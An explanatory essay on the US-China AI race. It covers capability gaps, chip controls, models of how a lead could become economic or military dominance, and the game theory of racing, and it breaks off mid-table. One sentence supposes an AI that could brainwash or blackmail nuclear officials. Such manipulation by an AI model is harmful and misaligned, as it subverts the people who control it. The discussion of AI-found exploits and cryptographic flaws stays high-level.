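# Should the AI race between great powers be managed, and what happens if one country gets far ahead?

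## What an AI race is and where the United States and China stand

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI). Both have nuclear weapons, and people in each country worry that the other will master the technology first and turn it into military and economic power. Politicians, executives and journalists often call this contest an arms race. It raises the questions of whether the two governments should limit the race by agreement or try to win it, and how dangerous it would be for one country to get far ahead.

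American officials talk openly about a race. The White House titled its AI Action Plan of July 2025 "Winning the Race" and named global dominance in AI as the goal. Vice President JD Vance has warned that Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." if they paused for safety. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes both to argue against them. The Chinese government had set its own targets in 2017, planning to catch up with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, according to *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), JPMorganChase's comparison of the two countries. Analysts disagree about whether China is pursuing the same goal as the United States, but American advances do cause alarm there. In April 2026 the US company Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model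 unusually good at finding flaws in software. One Chinese cybersecurity analyst, cited in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), compared China to someone sharpening swords in front of a Gatling gun.

Much of the fear is about AI more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence, which some writers shorten to ASI, is AI far more capable than humans at nearly every cognitive task. Since September 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence" for all AI, so in an official American document the phrase may refer to an ordinary chatbot. Compute is the computing power, mainly advanced chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. The underlying worry about one country getting far ahead is that AI could make it a hegemon, a state so much stronger than the others in its system that it can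 set most of the rules.

### What kind of contest it is

In an arms race, two or more rivals quickly build up a military or strategic capability, each because the others are doing so. If American and Chinese companies would build the same AI systems just as fast without a foreign rival, their rapid progress would not be an arms race.

A commercial contest is milder, since several firms can profit at once and a firm that loses a sale has no reason to fear for its safety. Much of AI development is this kind of contest, including in China. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin, who has spent 35 years building technology businesses in China for American companies, describes Chinese labs that compete fiercely with one another for users and revenue. He thinks neither government knew much about what the Chinese lab DeepSeek was doing before it became famous in January 2025, but he adds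 that the Chinese state can still direct these firms when it sees a vital interest at stake. The same model can also have both commercial and military uses. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

Arbel and Tokson argue that the AI race has no finish line, unlike the race to the Moon between the United States and the Soviet Union, because AI capabilities keep accumulating and rivals soon copy them. Anthropic, which wants the United States to have a large lead, agrees that there is no point after which one side has won for good. The best candidate for such a point is an AI that can improve itself, since its gains might compound faster than a rival could follow. Arbel and Tokson doubt that this would decide the race, because returns in technology usually diminish, and chips and electricity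 would still limit the leader's growth.

There is also a race over adoption, which the country that uses AI most widely in factories, offices, armies and foreign markets wins. JPMorganChase's analysts think the American government is betting that the most capable models will bring a strategic advantage nobody can match, while the Chinese government is betting that cheap, "good enough" AI spread through the whole economy will count for more. Graylin argues that Washington is running an arms race towards a finish line that does not exist, while China increasingly competes to get the rest of the world to build on its systems.

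### Time lead and capability lead

People usually measure the gap between the two countries in months. This is a time lead, or how long the trailing country would take to match the leader's current systems. A capability lead is how much more the leader's systems can do at a given moment. The time lead can shrink while the capability lead grows, or the reverse.

The same delay gives the leading country a larger advantage when progress is faster. Suppose the trailing country is always seven months behind and capability doubles at a steady rate. The leader's systems are then more capable by a factor of 2 raised to the power of the delay divided by the doubling time. If capability doubles every twelve months, the factor is 2^(7/12), or about 1.5. If it doubles every four months, the factor is 2^(7/4), or about 3.4. To keep the factor at 1.5 with the faster doubling, the trailing country would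 have to cut its delay to a little over two months.

Real rates probably lie in between. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that performance in some areas doubles every eight months. At that rate, a seven-month gap means about a 1.8-fold difference in performance.

Capability has no natural unit, so researchers combine the results of many tests, or benchmarks, into an index. On one of the best-known indexes, published by the research group Epoch AI, DeepSeek's V3.2 model, released on 1 December 2025, scored about 145. A Google model had reached a similar score that March, so the time lead was eight months. Google's newest model at the time, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 154, so the capability lead was nine points. The first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, came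 out in September 2024. Since then, the frontier, meaning the best score any model has reached, has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. Models that don't reason this way improved by only 6 points a year. A seven-month lead equals about eight points at the faster pace and three and a half at the slower one.

### The gap between the best models

The groups that run their own tests mostly put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones during 2026. Other estimates range from a few weeks to nine months, and they vary as much because of differences in method as because of any real change in the gap.

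Epoch AI has the longest record of the gap between American and Chinese models. In its data, which include models released up to December 2025, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. For 2026 the main official source is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI). In the spring it judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind. In the summer it tested GLM-5.2, released in June by the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model comparable overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then six months old, and in hacking skill to an Anthropic model that was four months old. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also found that the gap had narrowed, with two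 Chinese models trailing by four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

Those models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Most of the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models is a rough guide to the gap between the countries. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 open-weight models trailed by only four months on average, but that this amounted to eight points on its index. At the earlier pace, a seven-month lag also amounted to eight points. The two averages cover different models and periods, so the comparison is loose. Still, it is consistent with Chinese developers cutting their delay by nearly half without getting any closer in capability, because the frontier was moving faster.

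In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the leading American models on general tests but lagged in hacking, a specialised skill that matters a great deal to governments. Many commentators concluded from the release that the gap had gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the six-to-twelve-month lead that had reassured American policymakers might have collapsed. Analysts quoted by Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, spoke of a gap of "weeks". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, his evidence included a ranking in which Kimi K3 trailed only the two newest American models. But when UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together on hacking tasks, they found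 it significantly below the most recent frontier models.

Estimates in percentages look even more dramatic. Stanford University's AI Index put the best American model just 2.7% ahead in March 2026 and called the gap "effectively closed" (Business Today, 2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-run China Daily, put it at about 3%.

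Such percentages depend heavily on the choice of test. On one set of competition mathematics problems, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 98.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 100%, but the problems had become too easy to separate the two models. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that every benchmark is useful only for models from a certain period, so a single set of tests will mislead anyone comparing models across several years. They also think the recent Chinese progress is real, because hardly anyone did paid work with DeepSeek's model of January 2025, whereas Kimi K3 and Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 can do much of the coding that made Anthropic rich.

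Estimates in months also have problems. Companies release models in jumps, so an analyst has to either compare a Chinese model with the American one just above or below it, or fit smooth curves to both countries' results. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers the curves. Comparisons of public models also leave out unreleased ones. The newest figures are still mixed. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the lag could grow to nine months. A week later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Moonshot's latest model had matched an American closed model within 93 days, but was still 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on a separate index.

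China's position also depends partly on American work. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese labs achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States. The latter includes smuggled chips and distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. They would rather know how the gap would change if American companies slowed down, since labs that depend on American work would slow down too. Graylin objects that nearly all labs distil from one another, and that about half the world's AI researchers grew up and studied in China.

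None of the official testers is neutral. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, describes the centre as part of its effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". CAISI therefore has some reason to rate Chinese models poorly, but it publishes its scores and methods, and the British results are similar.

### Chips, energy and adoption

The American advantage is clearest in compute. Over three presidencies, Washington has used export controls, which are legal limits on selling certain goods abroad, to bar or restrict sales to China of the best AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. It has extended the controls to chip-design software and to the fast memory that AI chips need. China cannot get the Dutch company ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits. Washington has sometimes loosened the rules. It decided to allow sales of Nvidia's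 H200 chip, but Beijing made Chinese companies ask permission to buy it, and according to Graylin none had been sold by the spring of 2026.

Anthropic's paper cites an analysis that puts the computing power produced by Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites a study that forecasts an American compute advantage of about eleven to one if Washington tightens its controls. Anthropic has a stake in the issue because it competes with Chinese labs, and its paper argues for tighter controls to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The first figure compares only two companies, leaving out the chips that Google and Amazon design and the foreign chips that Chinese firms already own, rent or smuggle. The second assumes that the controls are tightened. Neither gives the two countries' actual shares of the world's compute, though both are consistent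 with JPMorganChase's view that hardware is the clearest American strength.

The United States also spends far more on AI than China. JPMorganChase researchers estimate that American firms spent $490 billion on AI in 2025. Stanford's figures, summarised by Caixin Global (2026), show $285.9 billion of private investment in the United States, with 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones.

China is stronger in most of what it takes to spread AI widely. Graylin reports that it adds more electricity capacity each year than the rest of the world combined and installs 54% of the world's new industrial robots. Developers have downloaded Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models more than 700 million times and built over 180,000 variants of them. More than 100 million people a day use Doubao, a chatbot from TikTok's parent company ByteDance. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter,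 a marketplace where developers choose among many companies' models, were Chinese. Chinese models launched early that year cost about a tenth as much to use as comparable American ones. China also has more competitive labs. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts dozens of strong Chinese labs against three American companies at the frontier. Anthropic argues, however, that large businesses still prefer closed American models and that Chinese labs have begun to keep their best work private. JPMorganChase concludes that the American lead is real but fragile, and that China is gaining in the areas where gains are hardest to reverse.

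### Three positions

People who accept most of these figures still disagree about what to do. Some want their country to build the largest lead it can and keep it. Anthropic's paper takes this view for the United States and its allies, while also supporting talks with Chinese experts on safety. Others want the two countries to keep competing within agreed limits. Arbel and Tokson, for example, want common safety standards, a measured pace at the frontier and international agreements on military AI. The most demanding proposal is for both countries to stop together. Neither would build systems beyond a certain level of capability until people know how to control them, and each would need some way to check that the other had stopped.

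## How a lead in AI could turn into power over other countries

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He meant a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder "achieve complete world domination". A country could have such an advantage and never use it, because the term describes only what the country could do.

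People who want the United States to win the race rarely use Bostrom's phrase. In an analysis for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes of "robust military superiority" instead but means much the same thing. Mateusz also complains that advocates of racing treat several separate claims as one. Some possible AI might let a superpower dominate the world, but it doesn't follow that the United States could build that AI soon, or that trying to would leave it better off once its rivals had responded.

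Today's American lead is a matter of months. For it to become domination, four things would have to be true:

1. The lead lasts or grows.
2. It turns into economic or military superiority.
3. Rivals can't neutralise that superiority.
4. The superiority arrives before they react.

If each of these had a 70% chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all four were true would be about 24%. But they aren't independent, because very fast AI progress would make every one of them more likely. Someone who expects such progress can therefore accept the whole argument without assuming that all four happen to be true for unrelated reasons.

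### Whether the lead lasts

A country with a lead in AI could extend it by using AI to do AI research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made this argument famous in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that once AI systems can replace human researchers, a company can run vast numbers of them day and night, and the improvements they make to AI also make them better researchers. He thought this "intelligence explosion" might make a lead of only a few months decisive, because AI could go from roughly human level to far above it in that time.

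Automating AI research could greatly widen the gap between the leader and a follower. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report for the American research institute RAND, cites estimates that better software now has the same effect as doubling the available compute every six months, and that automation could make this three to six times faster. At the current pace, the leader's software is about 2.2 times as effective as that of a follower seven months behind. If progress became four times as fast, the same delay would make it about 25 times as effective. The gap would stay that wide until progress slowed, and then the follower would catch up.

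An advantage in compute can also compound. A leader that earns more from AI can buy more chips, and with them it can train better models and serve more customers, which brings in more money.

Copying makes a lead harder to keep. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the example of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. The announcement, which included a graph of how performance rose with the computing power the model used to answer, was enough to make similar systems much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also train their own models on the outputs of any model the leader sells, or steal the leader's secrets. Aschenbrenner thought security at the American labs was so poor that China could steal the key algorithms or a finished model, and then start its own intelligence explosion.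 His argument for a decisive lead therefore depends on the labs becoming much more secure. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology whom the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes at length, expects Chinese labs to follow closely behind any American superintelligence, just as other countries followed the United States in building the atomic bomb.

In an online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one reader replied to Forethought that secrets would be much easier to keep once AIs did the research, because hardly any human would know them. That seems right about human spies, but if a company sells access to its best models, rivals can still train on their answers. The company could avoid this by keeping those models to itself, but it would give up revenue that would have paid for more chips.

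So far, the United States has kept its lead in AI but has not pulled far ahead. Chinese models have trailed American ones by months since 2023. The delays have been shorter in 2026, but it is not clear that the gap in capability has narrowed.

History also suggests that the country with the best inventions may not gain the most from them. Jeffrey Ding's Oxford thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding, 2021), compared two explanations of how new technology changes the ranking of great powers. The usual one is that a country gets ahead by dominating new industries and collecting monopoly profits from them. Ding proposed instead that power goes to the country that best spreads general-purpose technologies, such as machine tools or computers, through its economy, and that this depends more on a broad supply of ordinary engineers than on a few brilliant ones. He found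 that diffusion better explained Britain's rise in the first industrial revolution, the United States and Germany overtaking Britain in the second, and Japan's challenge to the United States in information technology.

Between 1870 and 1914, Britain, France and Germany were more advanced in science than the United States, and all three made very sophisticated machine tools. But American firms adopted machine tools across many more industries and used them to make goods from standard, interchangeable parts, as Ding explained in Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race for AI* (2022). New public universities trained mechanical engineers in every American state, while Britain trained too few engineers and Germany's had weak links to industry. A century later, Japan dominated the production of key electronics but fell further behind the United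 States in using computers.

If AI follows this pattern, a few months' lead in the best models will matter much less than how widely each country uses them. Ding warned that the effect on national productivity might take about four decades to appear. The pattern rests on only three cases, though, and AI may spread faster than machine tools did, partly because it can teach people how to use it. New technology also reaches some countries slowly. According to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. But Germany and the United States caught up with Britain within about a century, and China has far more in common with them than with Mali.

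### From a lead to a dominant economy

Economic growth could make a country dominant without any aggression. Modern economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same rate, their relative size doesn't change. Forethought notes that the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and would stay eight times as large if both grew at the same rate. But if AI and robots could do all the work, a country could use its output to build more of them, which would produce more output and pay for still more AI and robots. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger.

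In the simplest version, an economy that is twice as large has twice the growth rate. Output after t years is Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is output at the start and k measures how strongly size feeds growth. Suppose one economy starts twice as large as another, and they initially grow at 2% and 1% a year. After 40 years the larger economy has grown fivefold and the smaller one by two thirds, so the larger is now six times the size of the smaller. The formula eventually gives infinite output, which no real economy can reach, but it shows how a modest advantage could become overwhelming.

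Countries that trade freely share in each other's growth, so how fast they grow depends on the size of their trading bloc. Forethought puts the American share of world output at about 25%. If everyone else had the same technology and traded with one another, their bloc would have the other 75% and outgrow the United States. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest alone. Forethought considers that possible, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

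A lead in AI would raise a country's share of world output much less if other countries quickly copied its growth. Suppose a country with 26% of world output, close to the American share, grows at a fixed 30% a year because of AI while everyone else grows at 5%. Its output relative to theirs rises each year by a factor of 1.30/1.05, or about 1.24. It starts with 26/74, or about 35%, of their combined output and overtakes all of them combined in about five years. If the others learn to copy its growth after one year, its share of world output rises from 26% to 30% and then stays there. If they need three years, its share stops rising at 40%.

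Growth of 30% a year is also a bold assumption. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect even AGI to speed up growth much. In simulations by RAND researchers, AI that can replace people completely added an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual growth, compared with AI that only assists them. If only the leading country had such AI, and grew 3.8 points faster than the rest, it would need about 29 years to go from 26% of world output to half.

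Copying is also Forethought's main doubt. AI is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are outside the United States. American AI systems would probably teach German factory workers to build new robots, so the robots and the knowledge of how to make them would be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop American companies from making very profitable sales. Suddenly cutting off trade would also hurt the country that did it, because no country makes everything it needs. But a country that expected to double its output every year might accept a bad year or two. Forethought thinks that a bloc of allies shutting out authoritarian states, or a small group that had seized power, would be more likely to restrict trade in this way than an ordinary democratic government. The leader might also make a temporary advantage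 permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Forethought presents all of this as speculative.

Sytsma studies a similar question with a formal model of two economies, a leader and a follower. In this model, the leader has a decisive economic advantage when feedback keeps widening the gap until the follower can no longer restore the balance. The model tracks gaps in AI quality, AI use and hardware, each of which changes partly in proportion to its own size. A gap halves in under five years at a rate of −0.15 a year and doubles in about 17 months at +0.5.

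Gaps between countries in the quality and use of AI can sustain each other, even if each would shrink on its own. Suppose wide use yields data that improves the AI, and better AI encourages wider use. In Sytsma's model, the lead grows if the product of these two effects is greater than the product of the rates at which the two gaps would fade alone. For example, if each gap would fade at a rate of 0.2 a year and each effect is 0.3, the lead grows because 0.09 is greater than 0.04, even though the follower never stops copying.

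Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions. Between 39% and 62% of them ended with a hundredfold gap in income within 20 years, depending on how long the head start lasted and how quickly investment responded. About 20% converged. These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for the assumptions, so they are not real-world probabilities. In 96% of the extreme cases, a lead in AI quality directly sped up its own growth. Sytsma's range for that effect, from −0.30 to 0.50, makes it positive in more than 60% of all runs. Without this self-improvement, extreme dominance was possible but rare. Only 82 of roughly 1,500 such runs reached a hundredfold gap, nearly all because the leader kept reinvesting its income in hardware. The model leaves out other countries and assumes that AI is safe and can fully replace human labour.

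### From a lead to military superiority

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what better technology can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had no real advantage in numbers, but it destroyed the Iraqi army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. If superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into a decade, a lead of two or three years would give the same advantage. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, which at that rate would equal about six years of progress, well short of the Gulf War gap.

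That comparison assumes that armies can use new ideas as soon as AI produces them. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. An AI might design a superb drone swarm, but people would still have to build the factories, make thousands of small decisions, train the forces and overcome the objections of everyone who stood to lose. Fearon suspects that the greatest military benefit will go to the country that best uses AI to reorganise its arms industry, which he thinks depends mostly on its government and society. His view is close to Ding's view of industrial power, and it favours a country that is good at manufacturing over one that is only good at research. Aschenbrenner answers that robots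 will do the building, but people would first have to build a great many robots.

Winning battles is also different from controlling a country. Mateusz cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where a vastly stronger power failed to get the political outcome it wanted. He overstates the failure in Iraq, since the United States did overthrow Saddam Hussein in 2003. But Iraq proved very hard to govern afterward, even though its army had lost the 1991 ground war in 100 hours. Superior AI might make occupation easier by providing surveillance and robotic police that the United States lacked in those wars.

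### Whether rivals can neutralise it

China has nuclear weapons, so if the United States led in AI and wanted to dominate China, it would have to neutralize them. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could do this, and writes that with a couple of years' lead, "It would simply be no contest." Better sensors could find even the quietest submarines and the mobile missile launchers. Mouse-sized drones could slip into the country and sabotage its weapons, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile.

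Fearon replies that the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed the enemy's whole arsenal or a nearly perfect defence, and that AI is unlikely to provide either. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and buried stores of weapons at the same time, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse. Even with a 99% chance of destroying each of 200 warheads, an attacker would leave two intact on average, and would destroy all 200 only 13% of the time if the chances were independent.

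The defender could make the task harder by building decoys, choosing its movements at random and isolating its command systems more strictly from outside networks. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, they could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb that was smuggled in or carried by a long-range torpedo like Poseidon, which Russia has worked on partly because it worries about American missile defences.

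Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival. North Korea has 7% of the American population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States has not been able to make it give them up. Fearon compares conventional war to wrestling, which the stronger side tends to win, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome.

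This argument is convincing for a defender that has had time to prepare. Hidden weapons, decoys and better-protected command systems take time, and the defender has to know that it needs them. Fearon accepts that AI could improve the odds that a first strike against today's nuclear forces would succeed, though he doubts that many leaders would gamble on it. He also accepts that if one side could protect its own networks while disabling the other's military communications, its conventional forces would gain a large advantage, at least in the short run. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons, beyond saying that nuclear war might not be among the five biggest problems in that case.

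Nuclear weapons also protect only some countries and some interests. Early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and Fearon expects that AI could help an attacker seize similar territory, or help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally would have much less protection. The weapons also do little against a rival that outgrows everyone else, because a threat to start a nuclear war over another country's growth rate is hard to believe.

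### Whether it arrives before they react

In Sytsma's simulations, the follower usually had years to respond. A shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, reports that the hundredfold gap took a median of about 14.5 years to open when AI didn't improve itself and about ten years when it did, though some of the runs with self-improving AI took only three. But responses worked much better early. When the follower waited until the leader's income was five times its own, a broad effort to slow the leader's research and limit its hardware prevented the extreme outcome in only 12% of the runs with self-improving AI, compared with more than 90% of the runs without it.

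Hacking and codebreaking could give a country an advantage much sooner, because software needs no factories. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model a step up at a time when AI's hacking ability was already improving rapidly. By February the institute had cut its estimate of the doubling time for that ability from eight months to 4.7. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by a wide margin. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a country seven months behind has about a third of the leader's ability.

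Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about 15 benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend at writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a known flaw). The 90% interval was three to 13 months. The improvement in finding new flaws was harder to measure. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 262% above its 2025 level, but companies were also spending much more on looking for them. Mythos Preview found a single minor flaw in curl, one of the most heavily checked pieces of software in the world.

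Anthropic was seven months ahead of the trend, but its lead over rivals was smaller because GPT-5.5 was itself two to three months ahead of the trend. In late June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned about the growing speed and scale of AI-assisted attacks. The warning came less than three months after Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could confine powerful hacking tools to well-meaning users.

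Anthropic used its head start for defence, offering selected organisations up to $100 million in credits to find and repair flaws in their software. The repairs also protect other users of the same software, including those in rival countries. A government that wanted power over other countries would have kept the flaws secret and exploited them. In *A Mythos moment*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz expects AI to strengthen both attack and defence, but thinks the costs may favour attackers and that much will depend on who has access to the best tools.

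The second case, in cryptography, came closer to a secret national advantage. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described new attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher, but these attacks did not affect any system in use. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the American government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Their statement did not name the affected algorithms.

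The government had issued its own warnings three days earlier. The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the United States, called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). But in a joint statement with two other agencies, it said it saw no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how officials and the companies then coordinated their messages to calm people.

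So for a time, two American companies and their government knew of weaknesses in codes that other countries relied on. There is no public evidence that anyone used them to read or forge messages, and the companies say the public is in no immediate danger. Still, such knowledge could give a country power over others without an army, a large economy or any visible preparation, and its rivals couldn't react if they didn't know about it.

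The advantage was also easy to lose. Two companies made the discoveries independently, so a Chinese lab some months behind might well make them too, and the joint statement warns that "American labs are not the only research labs". Newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, already offered a remedy because they rest on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027. The United States also depended on the vulnerable codes, so it could not protect itself properly without revealing to everyone else that there was a problem.

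### The strongest and weakest premises

The best-supported premise is that a large and lasting lead in AI would bring some economic and military superiority. Leads in other technologies have done so before, and AI's hacking ability already has obvious military uses. The size of the advantage is far less certain, because it depends on factories, energy and widespread use of AI as well as on having the best model.

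A country could plausibly keep a lead of months. For the lead to grow until it is decisive, AI would have to greatly speed up its own development, and the leader would have to prevent copying much better than American companies have so far. Evidence that AI research was accelerating in the leading country but not in the other would greatly strengthen the case that the lead will last.

By exploiting a secret flaw in software or cryptography, a country could easily gain superiority before its rivals reacted. Rivals would have more time to react to economic or military growth, which happens in plain view. Even an economy growing 30% a year would take about five years to outgrow the rest of the world.

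The premise that rivals could not neutralise the leader's superiority is the weakest, at least when the rival has nuclear weapons and the leader wants to conquer it or dictate to it on matters it considers vital. Complete world domination is therefore unlikely unless AI progress is extremely fast and the leader moves before others can protect their arsenals. But a country can gain a great deal of power without dominating the world. Mateusz describes a United States that could win a war against China with heavy losses, or that negotiates from a much stronger position without being able to dictate terms. Such a leader could still put heavy pressure on countries that have no nuclear weapons and depend on its AI.

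## Why states race even when racing endangers them

A government can join an arms race even if all it wants is to be safe. When it builds weapons to protect itself, its neighbours can't be sure that it won't attack them, so they build weapons too, and everyone ends up less secure. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. It is worst when the same weapons serve for both attack and defence, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) point out in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for RAND. AI can serve both purposes, so although Anthropic shared Mythos Preview for defence, Chinese officials had no guarantee that it wouldn't be used against them.

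AI capabilities are also hard to measure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that governments can count a rival's planes and missiles much more easily than they can assess its AI capabilities, and that tests of AI are imprecise. Two governments could therefore disagree about which was stronger, and each could enter a crisis expecting to win. If progress became very fast, each would also worry that the other was about to pull far ahead.

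Rendall and colleagues don't think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet, but they fear that American leaders will provoke it into doing so. In 2024 a commission that reports to Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Donald Trump has since declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Such statements give Chinese officials a reason to speed up, even if they had not planned to race.

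Mutual fear explains why a race starts. It is harder to say whether two governments that both understood the danger could stop. Researchers have mostly approached this question with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Two mathematicians at RAND, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. In the usual story, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep silent than if both betray. Neither can therefore rely on the other's promise to keep silent unless something outside the game enforces it.

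In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Each will go for the stag if he trusts the other to do the same, and will otherwise settle for a rabbit. The game has two stable outcomes, one where both hunt the stag and one where both hunt rabbits, and both hunters prefer the first. Some of the papers below call this game a trust dilemma or a coordination game.

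The AI race could be either game. The following example is simplified and doesn't come from any published model. Two countries each choose whether to race or hold back. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0, and a catastrophe gives both countries a payoff of minus C. If both hold back, each gets 0.5. If only one races, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe, and otherwise that country wins. If both race, they rush more, which raises the risk to 25%, and otherwise each has an even chance of winning.

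Each cell below gives country A's expected payoff first and country B's second.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.15C, 0.85 − 0.15C |
| **A races** | 0.85 − 0.15C, −0.15C | 0.375 − 0.25C, 0.375 − 0.25C |

If C is 1, a catastrophe is as far below a safe loss as a safe win is above it. The result is a prisoner's dilemma:

| C = 1 | B holds back | B races |
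|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.15, 0.70 |
| **A races** | 0.70, −0.15 | 0.125, 0.125 |

Country A does better by racing whether B holds back (a payoff of 0.70 against 0.5) or races (0.125 against −0.15). The same is true of B, so both race and each gets 0.125, although each would get 0.5 if both held back.

If C is 3, the race becomes a stag hunt:

| C = 3 | B holds back | B races |
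|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.45, 0.40 |
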